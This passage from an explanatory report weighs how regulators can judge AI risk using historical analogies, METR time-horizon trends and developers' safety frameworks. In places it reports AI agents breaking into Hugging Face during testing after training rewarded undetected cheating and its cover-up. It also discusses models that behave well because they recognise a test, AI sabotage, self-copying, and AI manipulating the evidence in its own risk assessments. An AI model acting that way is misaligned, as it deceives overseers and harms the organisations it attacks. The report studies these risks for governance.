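Some people accept this and say that a broad class is only a starting point, which later evidence will correct. The size of the correction depends on how strong the evidence is. Suppose researchers find evidence that is ten times as likely if AI will cause extinction as if it won't. The analyst who began at 1% moves to about 9%, and the one who began at 25% moves to about 77%. They agree on the new evidence but still disagree about whether extinction is likely, only because they started with different lists.

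Freitas-Groff defends forecasting AI from past technologies by citing the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, who found that people usually forecast more realistically from similar past cases than from the details of the current case. He argues that if a method works where people can observe the results, they should also trust it where they cannot. The method works for a company estimating how long a construction project will take, because many similar projects exist. Whether it also works for AI depends on whether AI has similar past cases, which is the point in dispute.

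A broad class is as good a basis as any for someone who needs an answer and knows only that AI is a technology, but regulators know much more than that. They should also ask to see the results for several classes, so that nobody can present the 1% result without mentioning the 25% one.

The past is more useful for suggesting possible causes. Freitas-Groff reports that 62% to 80% of megafauna died out in the Americas and Australia, where humans arrived suddenly, compared with 11% to 26% in Africa and Eurasia, where humans had lived much longer. This suggests that a sudden arrival gave the animals less chance to adapt. Nobody can convert that pattern into a probability for AI, but it is a reason to measure how abruptly abilities increase from one model to the next, and whether defences can keep up.

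### Does "AI is different" excuse any claim?

The 2026 essay *But AI is Different*, which a blogger posted for an unnamed friend, objects that people who worry about AI use its novelty to dismiss all evidence. When told that societies have controlled coerced populations for millennia, they reply that a superintelligence would be more capable and more alien. When told that AI progress depends on building data centres, they reply that a smart enough system would find a way around that limit. Imagining a sufficiently powerful system lets them reject any historical comparison. The essay calls this reasoning "self-sealing" and says it explains why well-informed people put the risk anywhere from 1% to 50%.

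The criticism is right about some arguments. "A superintelligence would find a way" is compatible with any observation, so it cannot support a high estimate of risk. But the argument against outcome forecasts uses the difference between AI and past technologies only to set aside a base rate. Setting aside a reassuring base rate does not show that AI is dangerous, and anyone predicting a disaster still needs separate evidence of how it would happen.

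Anyone who claims that AI differs from past technologies should also name the feature that differs and say how to check for it. For instance, an AI system might be able to copy itself onto other computers, which a rebel in a coerced population cannot do. Researchers can test whether a given model has this ability, and if it repeatedly fails under realistic conditions, anyone who relied on that difference should become less worried. The sceptics' claim that a shortage of data centres is a bottleneck can also be tested. It would be wrong if progress continued at the same speed while the supply of chips stopped growing.

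The essay also argues that historians still dispute what ended slavery, despite having full archives, so predictions about an unprecedented system from abstract reasoning should be even less reliable. This is a strong reason for humility, but it also weakens the reassuring analogies, because nobody can be confident that AI shares the cause of a past change when that cause is itself uncertain. A reply posted under the essay, signed by an AI agent, similarly argues that putting an unprecedented system into a reference class is as hard to justify as taking it out.

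The essay adds that philosophical arguments of this kind have a poor forecasting record. This claim is itself an appeal to a base rate, but the essay does not count the cases. A fair count would include the times when something really was different, as when physicists said in 1939 that a single bomb might destroy a port.

### Does risk engineering rest on history too?

People trust the methods of nuclear and aviation engineers largely because those industries became safer while using them. A critic can therefore ask why a regulator may rely on the history of these methods but not on the history of technology in general. Answering the critic requires separating what follows by logic from what has only worked so far.

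| Practice | What follows by logic | What experience has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying the failure rates of safeguards | The product is correct if the rates are right and the failures are independent | That the failures are independent |
| Calculating an upper bound from clean trials | The bound holds if every trial has the same risk and none affects another | That the trials are alike |
| Comparing a risk with a limit | A system whose risk is above the limit does not meet it | That enforcing such limits prevents accidents |
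| Having someone independent check the work | Nothing | That independent reviewers find errors the designers missed |

The middle column contains conditional statements that would be true even if no reactor had ever been built. A regulator can apply them to AI without assuming that AI resembles any other technology, but can draw conclusions from them only by supplying their premises. The right-hand column contains claims about the world, and evidence for them in one industry does not automatically apply to another.

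The critic is therefore partly right, and step 5 of the argument is slightly too strong. The reasoning is valid if the decision has the same form, but to expect a practice to reduce accidents, a regulator also needs reason to think that whatever made it work elsewhere is present in AI. Outcome forecasts have to pass the same test, and some practices pass it more easily than others. Independent review helps because people overlook flaws in their own work, especially when a delay would cost their employer money, and both conditions clearly hold at AI companies. Layers of safeguards need new evidence, because AI models may share weaknesses that a pump and a relief valve do not.

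Regulators can also obtain such evidence before a disaster. They could plant a known fault in a model, give the model to several teams of reviewers, and count how many teams find the fault. If most miss it, the regulators learn that review is not working and can change the procedure. Nobody can run a comparable trial of the prediction that AI will turn out like electricity.

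## Testing a particular claim that rests on history

Many people who cite the past in arguments about AI pick one or two earlier cases rather than calculate a base rate, and argue that AI will go the same way for the same reason. Such a claim can be right about one thing and wrong about another, so someone judging it should ask four questions.

1. Does the claim infer that something is possible, how a mechanism works, how fast something goes, or how it ends?
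2. Which features of the old case produced the result?
3. Does AI share those features?
4. What observation would show that the comparison has failed?

The answer to question 1 determines how much evidence the claim needs. A single aeroplane flight in 1903 proved that powered flight was possible. To explain how wings produce lift, engineers had to find out which conditions mattered. To predict how quickly air travel would grow, they also had to know how strong those conditions would be in later decades. Nobody in 1903 could have worked out from the flight whether aeroplanes would do more good than harm. People often draw conclusions about the outcome of a technology from evidence about its mechanism or speed.

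### Slow diffusion and "normal technology"

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI with electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform society, but gradually. They mean the title as a description of today's AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest when it describes a mechanism, in which a new ability affects society only after passing through several stages. Narayanan gives an example from software in his slides *AI as Normal Technology*. Researchers develop a language model, a company builds a code editor around it, individuals start making simple apps, and eventually people and organisations change how they work. Each stage has its own speed limit, and a better model does little to speed up the later ones. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore say in *A guide to understanding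 AI as normal technology* (2025) that neither a disappointing new model nor an impressive one should change anybody's mind about their thesis.

Electricity illustrates this mechanism. A steam engine drove all the machines in a factory through one long shaft, and an owner who replaced the engine with a large electric motor gained little. The big gains came from giving each machine its own motor, which meant rearranging the building and retraining the workers. Electric motors supplied about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, and about half some twenty years later. You On AI Field Guide's *AI as Normal Technology* attributes the delay to the factory floor, the supply chain and the labour market all having to change together.

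Hospitals and law firms share these features. They have to reorganise work, satisfy regulators and decide who is liable for mistakes. The guide cites a survey in which the share of American doctors asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. But AI does not need new wiring, so a company can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people on the day of its release. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this probably makes diffusion slightly faster, though they insist that having access to a model is not the same as using it.

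Adoption data from 2026 support the distinction, but they don't show that adoption is always slow. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day at list prices in October, 62% more than in September. The top tenth of researchers by use each used at least $23,000 worth, nearly ten times the median. So use varies widely even among colleagues with the same access, as the mechanism implies. But a 62% rise in a month is far faster than the spread of electric motors. AI developers face few of the barriers that slow hospitals, since their researchers write software all day and need no regulator's permission to change how they do it.

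Much of the danger arises where adoption is fastest. The agents that broke into other organisations in 2026 did so during testing, before any customer had adopted them, although Narayanan and Kapoor hold that risks materialise in deployment rather than development. Criminals also have no liability insurers or professional bodies to satisfy, so they may adopt a new model sooner than the hospitals they attack.

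As part of their thesis, Narayanan and Kapoor tell people who expect a rapid transformation that 2027 will look much like 2025. The history of electricity supports this forecast only if the same barriers control everything important about AI. They also observe that Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who expects rapid progress, wrote an essay in 2021 that was eerily accurate about the technology of the following years but mostly wrong about its social effects. That is evidence that social effects are hard to predict, which counts against a calm forecast as much as an alarming one.

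*AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that gradual impacts would not show that AI is continuous with past technologies, since the impacts may be gradual only at first. Narayanan and Kapoor reply to such worries that many limits on AI's power lie outside the technology, so AI cannot remove them by improving its own design. But they acknowledge that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems. The comparison with past technologies would also fail if hospitals reorganised their work around AI within two or three years under today's rules. Until then, the mechanism is a sound guide to how quickly ordinary organisations will change, but a poor guide to dangers that don't depend on those organisations.

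### New risks that resemble old ones

The two writers in Breakthrough Journal who compared the 2026 incidents to test flights also argue that new risks usually resemble old ones more than people acknowledge. They conclude that the remedies are more readily available and less sweeping than either those who predict catastrophe or their critics suggest. They say they have no special expertise in AI, and draw on their careers distinguishing real environmental dangers from apocalyptic claims.

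Their case is strongest on how AI causes harm. The agents that broke into Hugging Face used methods that human hackers have used for decades. The writers also explain the agents' behaviour without assuming that the agents have a will. Training rewarded undetected cheating, which reinforced both the cheating and the cover-up, much as people who profit from bad behaviour tend to repeat it.

They make a similar point about extinction. A 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there are too few warheads, but considered it plausible that AI could cause extinction by secretly making enough potent greenhouse gas. The writers ask why an AI system able to commandeer that much industry could not make more warheads. They would rather people worked on the familiar and terrible enough danger of a nuclear war that killed hundreds of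 millions.

One way to test the claim is to ask why the old defences worked. Some block a route of attack, as when a software update removes a flaw so that neither a person nor a program can exploit it. Others work because human attackers need sleep and wages and fear prison, but AI agents have none of these limits.

Suppose a company's defences stop 999 of every 1,000 attempts to break in. A human gang that makes 100 attempts a month would get in about once every ten months. AI agents that make 100,000 attempts a month would get in about 100 times a month, even if they used the same methods. The kind of risk would be the same, but the old level of defence would no longer be adequate. Copying also matters, because a habit that a model acquires in training is present in every copy, whereas an employee who learns to cheat is one person.

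The word "usually" is harder to defend, because the writers do not count the cases. Even with an accurate count, we would know little about the exceptions, which may do the most damage. Around 1930, manufacturers began using chlorofluorocarbons in refrigerators to replace poisonous or flammable gases. The new chemicals were safer by every familiar test. Chemists did not work out until 1974 that the chemicals would destroy the ozone layer.

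The comparison would fail if AI caused serious harm despite familiar defences that were in place and working. The Hugging Face break-in is not such a case, because OpenAI's test environment was poorly secured. A regulator could keep checking the comparison by requiring anyone who reports an incident to say whether a standard defence would have stopped the agents. In the meantime, the claim is a good reason to install the standard defences first, but not to stop looking for unfamiliar dangers.

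### Learning from accidents

People often cite aviation and nuclear power as dangerous industries that became safe by studying their failures. Arnold Barnett, who studies aviation safety at MIT, and a colleague estimate that a passenger's risk of death fell from 1 in 350,000 per boarding in 1968–77 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22, a 39-fold improvement. The strongest version of the argument from these examples is that AI developers can improve in the same way, because people now know how to investigate accidents and share the results.

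The Comet, the first jet airliner, shows what such learning requires. In 1954 two Comets broke up over the Mediterranean within three months, killing everyone on board. Investigators recovered much of one wreck from the seabed. They put another Comet in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered its cabin pressure to imitate thousands of flights, until the weakened metal split. Manufacturers designed later airliners to withstand repeated pressurisation. This worked because the losses were limited, the evidence survived, the investigators could reproduce the failure in an identical aircraft, and airlines had stopped flying the others.

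The AI incidents of 2026 share several of these features. People survived them, the developers had records of what the agents did, and they could run the same models again. A developer can also correct every copy of a model at once, which is easier than repairing a fleet, but it may replace the model before anyone understands the failure. Outside investigators lack the access that the law gives them in aviation. METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models, sent four researchers to Anthropic for 11 weeks to study how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from the published findings as proprietary, and that access for groups like METR still depends on company policy.

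The largest difference lies in accidents that nobody could recover from. Suppose an industry halves its accident rate after every serious accident. Ten accidents would then make it about 1,000 times safer. But if each accident has a 1 in 10 chance of being unrecoverable, the chance of surviving all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The other 65% of such industries would suffer an unrecoverable accident along the way and never produce that safety record.

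Learning from accidents also slows as it succeeds, because there are fewer accidents to learn from. If this industry starts with ten accidents a year, the expected wait doubles each time, from 0.1 years for the first accident to 51.2 for the tenth, and all ten take about 102 years. If near misses were 100 times as common and the industry learned as much from each, the same progress would take about a year. Even then, somebody has to pass the lessons on. The lesson of Davis-Besse had not reached the operators at Three Mile Island, and after that accident American nuclear companies set up an institute to share such experience.

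If AI developers keep reporting incidents with causes that they or their competitors had already identified, they are not learning, however many reports they publish. Learning from incidents can work for failures that people survive and understand. It does not support the forecast that AI will become safe, because we cannot assume that all the serious failures will be of this kind.

#### Normal accidents and high reliability

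Two theories differ on how far careful organisations can prevent accidents. One is normal accident theory, which the American sociologist Charles Perrow set out in 1984 in response to the Three Mile Island accident. He thought serious accidents were inevitable in systems with two properties. Interactive complexity means that small failures can combine in ways that the designers did not foresee and the operators cannot understand at the time. Tight coupling means that one event leads to the next too quickly for anyone to intervene. Adding a safeguard can make matters worse, because the new part can also interact with the rest.

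High reliability theory came from researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, who studied organisations that ran hazardous operations with remarkably few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. The researchers attributed this record to constant training, back-up systems, attention to small errors, and a willingness to let whoever knew most take charge in an emergency, regardless of rank.

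The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the theories in 1993, using the history of American nuclear weapons. He found many alarming near misses, including some that safeguards had caused, although the absence of an accidental nuclear war seemed to favour high reliability theory. In 1968, for example, a bomber carrying nuclear bombs crashed near an American radar base in Greenland. It had been circling the base to provide a second way of telling whether anyone had attacked it.

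Both theories make claims about mechanism, so a regulator can ask whether AI has the features they describe. Systems of many agents that share tools and messages are interactively complex, and they are tightly coupled because the agents can act faster than a person can follow. But a developer can loosen the coupling, for example by delaying irreversible actions until a person approves them. High reliability is harder to copy, because an aircraft carrier's crew practises the same operations thousands of times on equipment that changes slowly, while AI companies are racing each other and replace their models every few months.

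The theories are also hard to refute. Defenders of normal accident theory can say that any safe system just hasn't had its accident yet, and defenders of high reliability theory can say that any organisation that fails was never truly reliable. A regulator could test the theories by comparing incident rates across developers. High reliability theory would gain support if careful companies had far fewer serious incidents per million agent runs. If minor failures kept combining to cause serious incidents at those companies too, that would support Perrow's normal accident theory.

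### Extending AI's own trend

A forecaster can extrapolate from AI's own record instead of comparing AI with other technologies. The best-known data for this are METR's time horizons. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has a model attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to how long a task takes people. The 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which that chance is one half. It measures the difficulty of the tasks the model can handle, not how long the model works.

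*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. Such trends can last. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* compares METR's chart with Moore's law, the chipmakers' doubling trend, which held for more than 50 years. The strongest version of the claim is only that, unless something changes, the next year will probably continue the trend of the last few.

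The forecast still depends on which years the forecaster counts.

1. In January 2026 METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released in November 2025, at 320 minutes.
2. On the trend from 2019 to 2025, horizons grew about 3.4 times a year. That gives 320 × 3.4 = 1,088 minutes, or about 18 hours, in November 2026.
3. On the trend since 2024, they grew about 17 times a year. That gives 320 × 17 = 5,440 minutes, or about 91 hours.

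Both calculations use METR's data, but their forecasts differ by a factor of five, so the reference class problem arises even within a single trend. In March 2026, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had raised recent values by up to about a quarter. The correction could lower the forecasts to about 15 and 73 hours.

#### What METR measured

The table compares the two trends, starting from the uncorrected 320 minutes, with the next readings for Anthropic's models.

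| Model | Trend from 2019 to 2025 | Trend since 2024 | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 7 hours | 9 hours | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, March 2026 | 8 hours | 14 hours | at least 16 hours |

Both readings are above both trends. But *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, which includes both forecasts. The Mythos reading is stronger evidence that the slower trend was too slow, since that trend would not have reached 16 hours until about October.

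When METR published the Mythos result in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had then. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs longer tasks that the model mostly fails, and few of these are left once the model solves some of the hardest ones. Suppose only five tasks were longer than 16 hours and a model solved three. Its true success rate on such tasks could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. METR therefore could not use the old tasks to determine whether 18 or 91 hours was the better forecast.

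On 20 November METR published results from a set of much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents these results as evidence about AI's ability to speed up AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker at work that requires judgement. METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, although the best models had improved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year.

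Measuring AI ability by how long tasks take people also has problems. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in those times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people could more than double or halve the horizons, so the growth rate is more trustworthy than any particular number of hours. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, so going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

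#### Has the process changed?

A trend continues only while its causes do. For years, people did nearly all the research that made models better. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes METR's finding that scores on Anthropic's own capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. By October 2026, METR found, most of the speedup came from AI's help. If time horizons had sped up from the slower trend by the same factor, the forecast would rise from 18 hours to about 55, with a range of 33 to 164 hours across that interval.

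The cause of the acceleration is still in dispute. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano suggesting that increased spending and other inputs explain much of it. Anthropic's redactions make the dispute hard for outsiders to settle. Either explanation undermines a simple extrapolation, because AI's help could make progress faster still and spending cannot keep growing at the same rate forever.

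#### From test tasks to real work

METR's main tasks are self-contained, and a computer can check the answers. Witkin adds in *Against the METR graph* that few of them involve a penalty for mistakes or require the model to deal with anyone else. Real work is messier than these tasks. OpenAI estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours. The task length at which the agents succeeded half the time on this work was therefore at or below two to four hours, far short of either 18 or 91 hours. The success rate also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

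At a stricter standard of 80% success, Naam calculates horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, 33 and 41 times shorter than extrapolations from METR's data. This is partly because METR times people who are new to a task, while an expert who knows the project can be up to ten times faster. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a similar shortfall at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The organisation gave six leading models some of its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees.

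These results are evidence against reading a time horizon as a measure of what AI can do in a job. They do not show that progress has stalled, because success on OpenAI's four-to-eight-hour tasks nearly tripled in seven months. To make a testable claim, a forecaster should state the measure, the starting year and the margin of error beforehand. For instance, the forecast of 18 hours could count as wrong if a test with enough long tasks gave a result below 9 hours or above 36.

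### Which inferences passed

The four claims contain inferences of every kind, and the evidence supports some much better than others.

| Kind of inference | Examples from the four claims | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Something is possible | A dangerous industry can become much safer | Passed |
| How a mechanism works | Organisations adopt slowly; old defences block old routes; people learn from failures they survive | Passed where AI shares the features |
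| How fast something goes | Time horizons will keep growing exponentially | Passed for about a year, on similar tasks |
| How fast something goes | AI's effects will spread as slowly as electricity | Failed as a general claim |
| How it ends | AI will become safe, as aviation did | Failed |

The inferences about mechanisms are the most useful to a regulator, because each one identifies something to inspect or change. If learning depends on surviving evidence, the regulator can require developers to keep their agents' records. It can also require a delay before irreversible actions if tight coupling makes accidents harder to stop.

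## Judging a developer's claim that its risk is acceptable

A regulator who cannot predict how AI will turn out can still ask a developer to justify a particular decision. Developers give their reasons in safety frameworks, which are standing policies on catastrophic risk, and in reports on particular models. A reader can ask six questions about either kind of document.

1. Which harm does the developer mean, and over what period?
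2. What is the limit, and who set it?
3. What residual risk does the developer estimate, and with what range?
4. Does the case rest on a risk model, a test record or a comparison?
5. Who checked it?
6. What happens if the risk exceeds the limit?

Here is an invented set of answers. The harm is an attack that kills 1,000 or more people with the model's help within a year of release. A regulator has limited the probability of this harm to 1 in 100,000. The developer estimates a residual risk of 1 in 400,000, with a range from 1 in 4 million to 1 in 50,000. It used an event tree to make the estimate, and an outside team checked the work. The developer will withdraw the model if the estimate rises above the limit.

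These answers are clear enough to criticise. The top of the range is twice the limit, so the regulator has to decide whether the best estimate or the top of the range must comply. The developer has also ignored the chance that its event tree is wrong. If that chance is 1 in 100, and the risk would be 1 in 1,000 if the tree were wrong, this possibility alone contributes 1 in 100,000. The total is then about 1 in 80,000, so even the best estimate exceeds the limit.

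### The harm and the limit

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) covers existential threats and "fundamental destabilization of global systems". It includes new biological and chemical weapons only if they could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. The policy does not state the period over which risk should be measured. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months, so a reader might take the period to be the time until the next report. A risk of 1 in 10,000 every three months is about 1 in 2,500 a year.

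OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Ransomware that cost small companies $100 million a year would not count. That is reasonable in a policy on catastrophes, but "acceptable" then applies only to the harms the policy covers. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for legal purposes, covers catastrophic risks as California defines them and systemic risks as the European Union defines them, mainly for models already released.

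Judging a developer's claim also requires knowing which stage of development it covers. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, tie a safety case to the decision to deploy a system in a given context. The guidelines on safety cases that OpenAI published in September 2026 apply earlier, during training. They cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of the finished model inside or outside the company, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Meeting them therefore does not show that a developer should release the model.

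Neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's framework states a maximum probability of harm. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) and *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) both rely on the idea of sufficiency. The second describes the reviews that OpenAI now holds before each stage. The table gives the wording that comes closest to a limit.

| Source | Wording |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, on weapons | A "strong argument" that users will not become "significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm" |
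| Anthropic, on sabotage by AI | A "strong argument" against "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe" |
| OpenAI, before release | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize the associated risk of severe harm" |
| OpenAI, at each stage | Protections "sufficient for the model's capabilities and access" |

The two Anthropic entries are recommendations for the whole industry, and the company writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

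Suppose the chance of a catastrophic attack is 1 in 10,000 a year without a new model and 1.5 in 10,000 with it. One reviewer might call this 50% increase significant. Another might call the extra 1 in 20,000 too small to matter, although it would add 1,000 expected deaths a year for an attack that would kill 20 million people. The policy's wording supports both readings.

### How twelve frameworks scored

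Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded twelve companies' safety frameworks in December 2025. They turned Campos and colleagues' proposal for managing AI risk into 65 weighted criteria on identifying, analysing, treating and governing risk. For each company, they published a score on every criterion, with supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

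Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best company on each criterion would have scored 54% overall, but only 39% in risk analysis and evaluation, which includes setting a limit, compared with 75% in governance. Companies can copy a good committee structure from other industries more easily than they can copy a good risk estimate.

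The graders scored twelve companies on defining a risk tolerance, meaning the most risk a company will accept, expressed as a probability and a severity. All twelve scored below 25%. They lost points for using words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. A rule that no single failed safeguard may let an attacker get usable help would count as a measurable condition, even though it isn't a probability.

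Stelling and colleagues want companies to state an explicit risk tolerance. A company without one still sets a limit through its choice of safeguards, but outsiders can hardly question that limit. A written tolerance also makes it obvious when a company later weakens its standards. Stelling and colleagues want each company to pair a measurable sign of danger with a measurable standard for its safeguards, and to use a risk model to show that the pair keeps the residual risk within the tolerance. For instance, a company might decide that once a model can guide a beginner through half the steps of a dangerous procedure, its filter has to stop 999 attempts in 1,000. Without a tolerance, the company has no basis for choosing 999 over 990.

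The scores measure whether a company has put a commitment in writing. They don't measure how good the commitment is or whether the company follows it. The graders all worked at SaferAI, and one, Siméon Campos, was the lead author of the proposal behind the criteria, so a low total partly means that a company has not adopted SaferAI's preferred scheme. The result on risk tolerance is harder to dismiss, because anyone can check a framework for a measurable condition. The grading came before Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, but the new policy has no probability limit either.

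### What "low" rests on

Anthropic's Risk Reports must assess the risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. The company promises to acknowledge a significant absolute risk even where its own models add little to it, but does not commit to giving a number or range. In a pilot report published in October 2025, Anthropic judged the sabotage risk from its model Claude Opus 4 to be very low but not completely negligible.

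Nobody can compare that rating with a numerical limit. Many people would call both a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance and a 1 in 1 million yearly chance very low. If the catastrophe would kill 8 million people, the first means 8,000 expected deaths a year and the second means 8.

A reader can see what supports such a rating by sorting the argument into the three types that Stelling and colleagues list. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model cannot do the dangerous thing. This claim depends on tests and may not hold for the next model. In a control argument, the developer claims that safeguards would prevent the harm even if the model could cause it, which depends on how often the safeguards fail together. In an alignment argument, the developer claims that the model is unlikely to try. This argument is the most vulnerable of the three to a model that behaves well because it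 has recognised a test.

Anthropic expects its case on sabotage to rely at first on its models being unable to carry it out, and to need the other arguments as models improve. It also warns that AI systems may eventually do much of the research behind a risk assessment, and could then manipulate the evidence. A reader should therefore ask which evidence came from the system being assessed or a closely related one.

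OpenAI's guidelines include a heading on whether the account of residual risk is complete. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thinks the guidelines would greatly improve on current practice, but worries about their reliance on lists and doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. The worry is fair, because a developer can deal with every risk on its list and still miss a serious one that the list leaves out.

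A developer may also argue from marginal risk, which is the risk its system adds to what already exists. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies do this, using their competitors as the baseline. If such an argument plays a major part in a decision at Anthropic, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (a separate body that appoints some of the directors) must approve the Risk Report. Otherwise, two executives can approve it.

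### Who checks the work

Those two executives, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may train or release. The policy requires outside review only if the Trust asks for it, or if a report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits too much for an outside researcher to judge its conclusions.

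A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI's help with research has plausibly doubled the pace of progress, so that two years of progress happen in one. If the effective computing power behind models normally grows 9-fold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold. This test is demanding and covers only AI research, so a model could be very helpful to someone making a weapon without triggering a compulsory outside review.

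The rules for reviewers are fairly strict. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they can publish their disagreements. The schedule is weaker, because a critical review could appear a month after customers start using the model. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving it, normally after the two executives have approved it, and have 30 days to comment. Anthropic says it will try to have outside reviews finished before the board considers the report.

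For training runs, OpenAI does more of the checking before the decision. According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese press account by 卜, an employee who did not write the safety case must look for flaws in it and independently assess the risk in a written dissent. The training team must reply. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run.

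All these people work for OpenAI, which fired three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026, including a co-leader of its safety cases programme. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the firings have made former colleagues afraid to speak. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes the company's reply that the three had broken clear rules on sensitive information and that the decision had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. An outsider can't settle this dispute, but if employees are afraid, a written dissent from one of them is weaker evidence, whether or not the fear is justified.

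OpenAI has also let in outsiders, signing agreements with four organisations in November, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending a team of six for four months to test four claims, including that training did not encourage models to subvert their safeguards. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any removal affects its conclusions, and it will list the questions it could not assess. The blogger welcomes the arrangement but objects that it falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged.

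### What happens above the limit

OpenAI's firmest rules concern alarms. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the training run pauses automatically. If someone discovers a flaw that could invalidate a safety case, the company must start its plan to pause every run that depends on that case. An auditor could use the records to check whether the company followed both rules. But a run that raises no alarm can continue however high its risk is, because the reported rules include no maximum probability of harm.

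The Preparedness Framework has two capability thresholds for whole models. A model that reaches the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches the Critical level also needs them during development. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that an internal advisory group makes recommendations and management decides. OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided the overall level of risk does not rise. These terms date from 2025. In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that the company was preparing a new version.

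*All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison on the forum LessWrong, quotes Google DeepMind's rule that "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review and approve the response when a model reaches an alert threshold. The rule's examples of such bodies are all councils within Google. The rule specifies who will decide, but not how much risk they may accept or whether they have to stop.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) previously committed the company not to train or release models that could cause a catastrophe without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". Anthropic now commits to delay in two situations.

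- Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It will then wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument. It will then wait until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

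This leaves out a close race in which at least one competitor has weak safeguards. Anthropic says it "would strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but does not commit to doing so. It argues that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. The company thinks this situation is likely enough to prepare for.

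The reasoning may be right, but it removes the commitment when total risk would probably be highest. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* calls the change from an unconditional policy to a conditional one "massive". Anthropic can still choose to wait, as it did in November 2026, but nobody outside the company can count on it to do so.

### What the law adds

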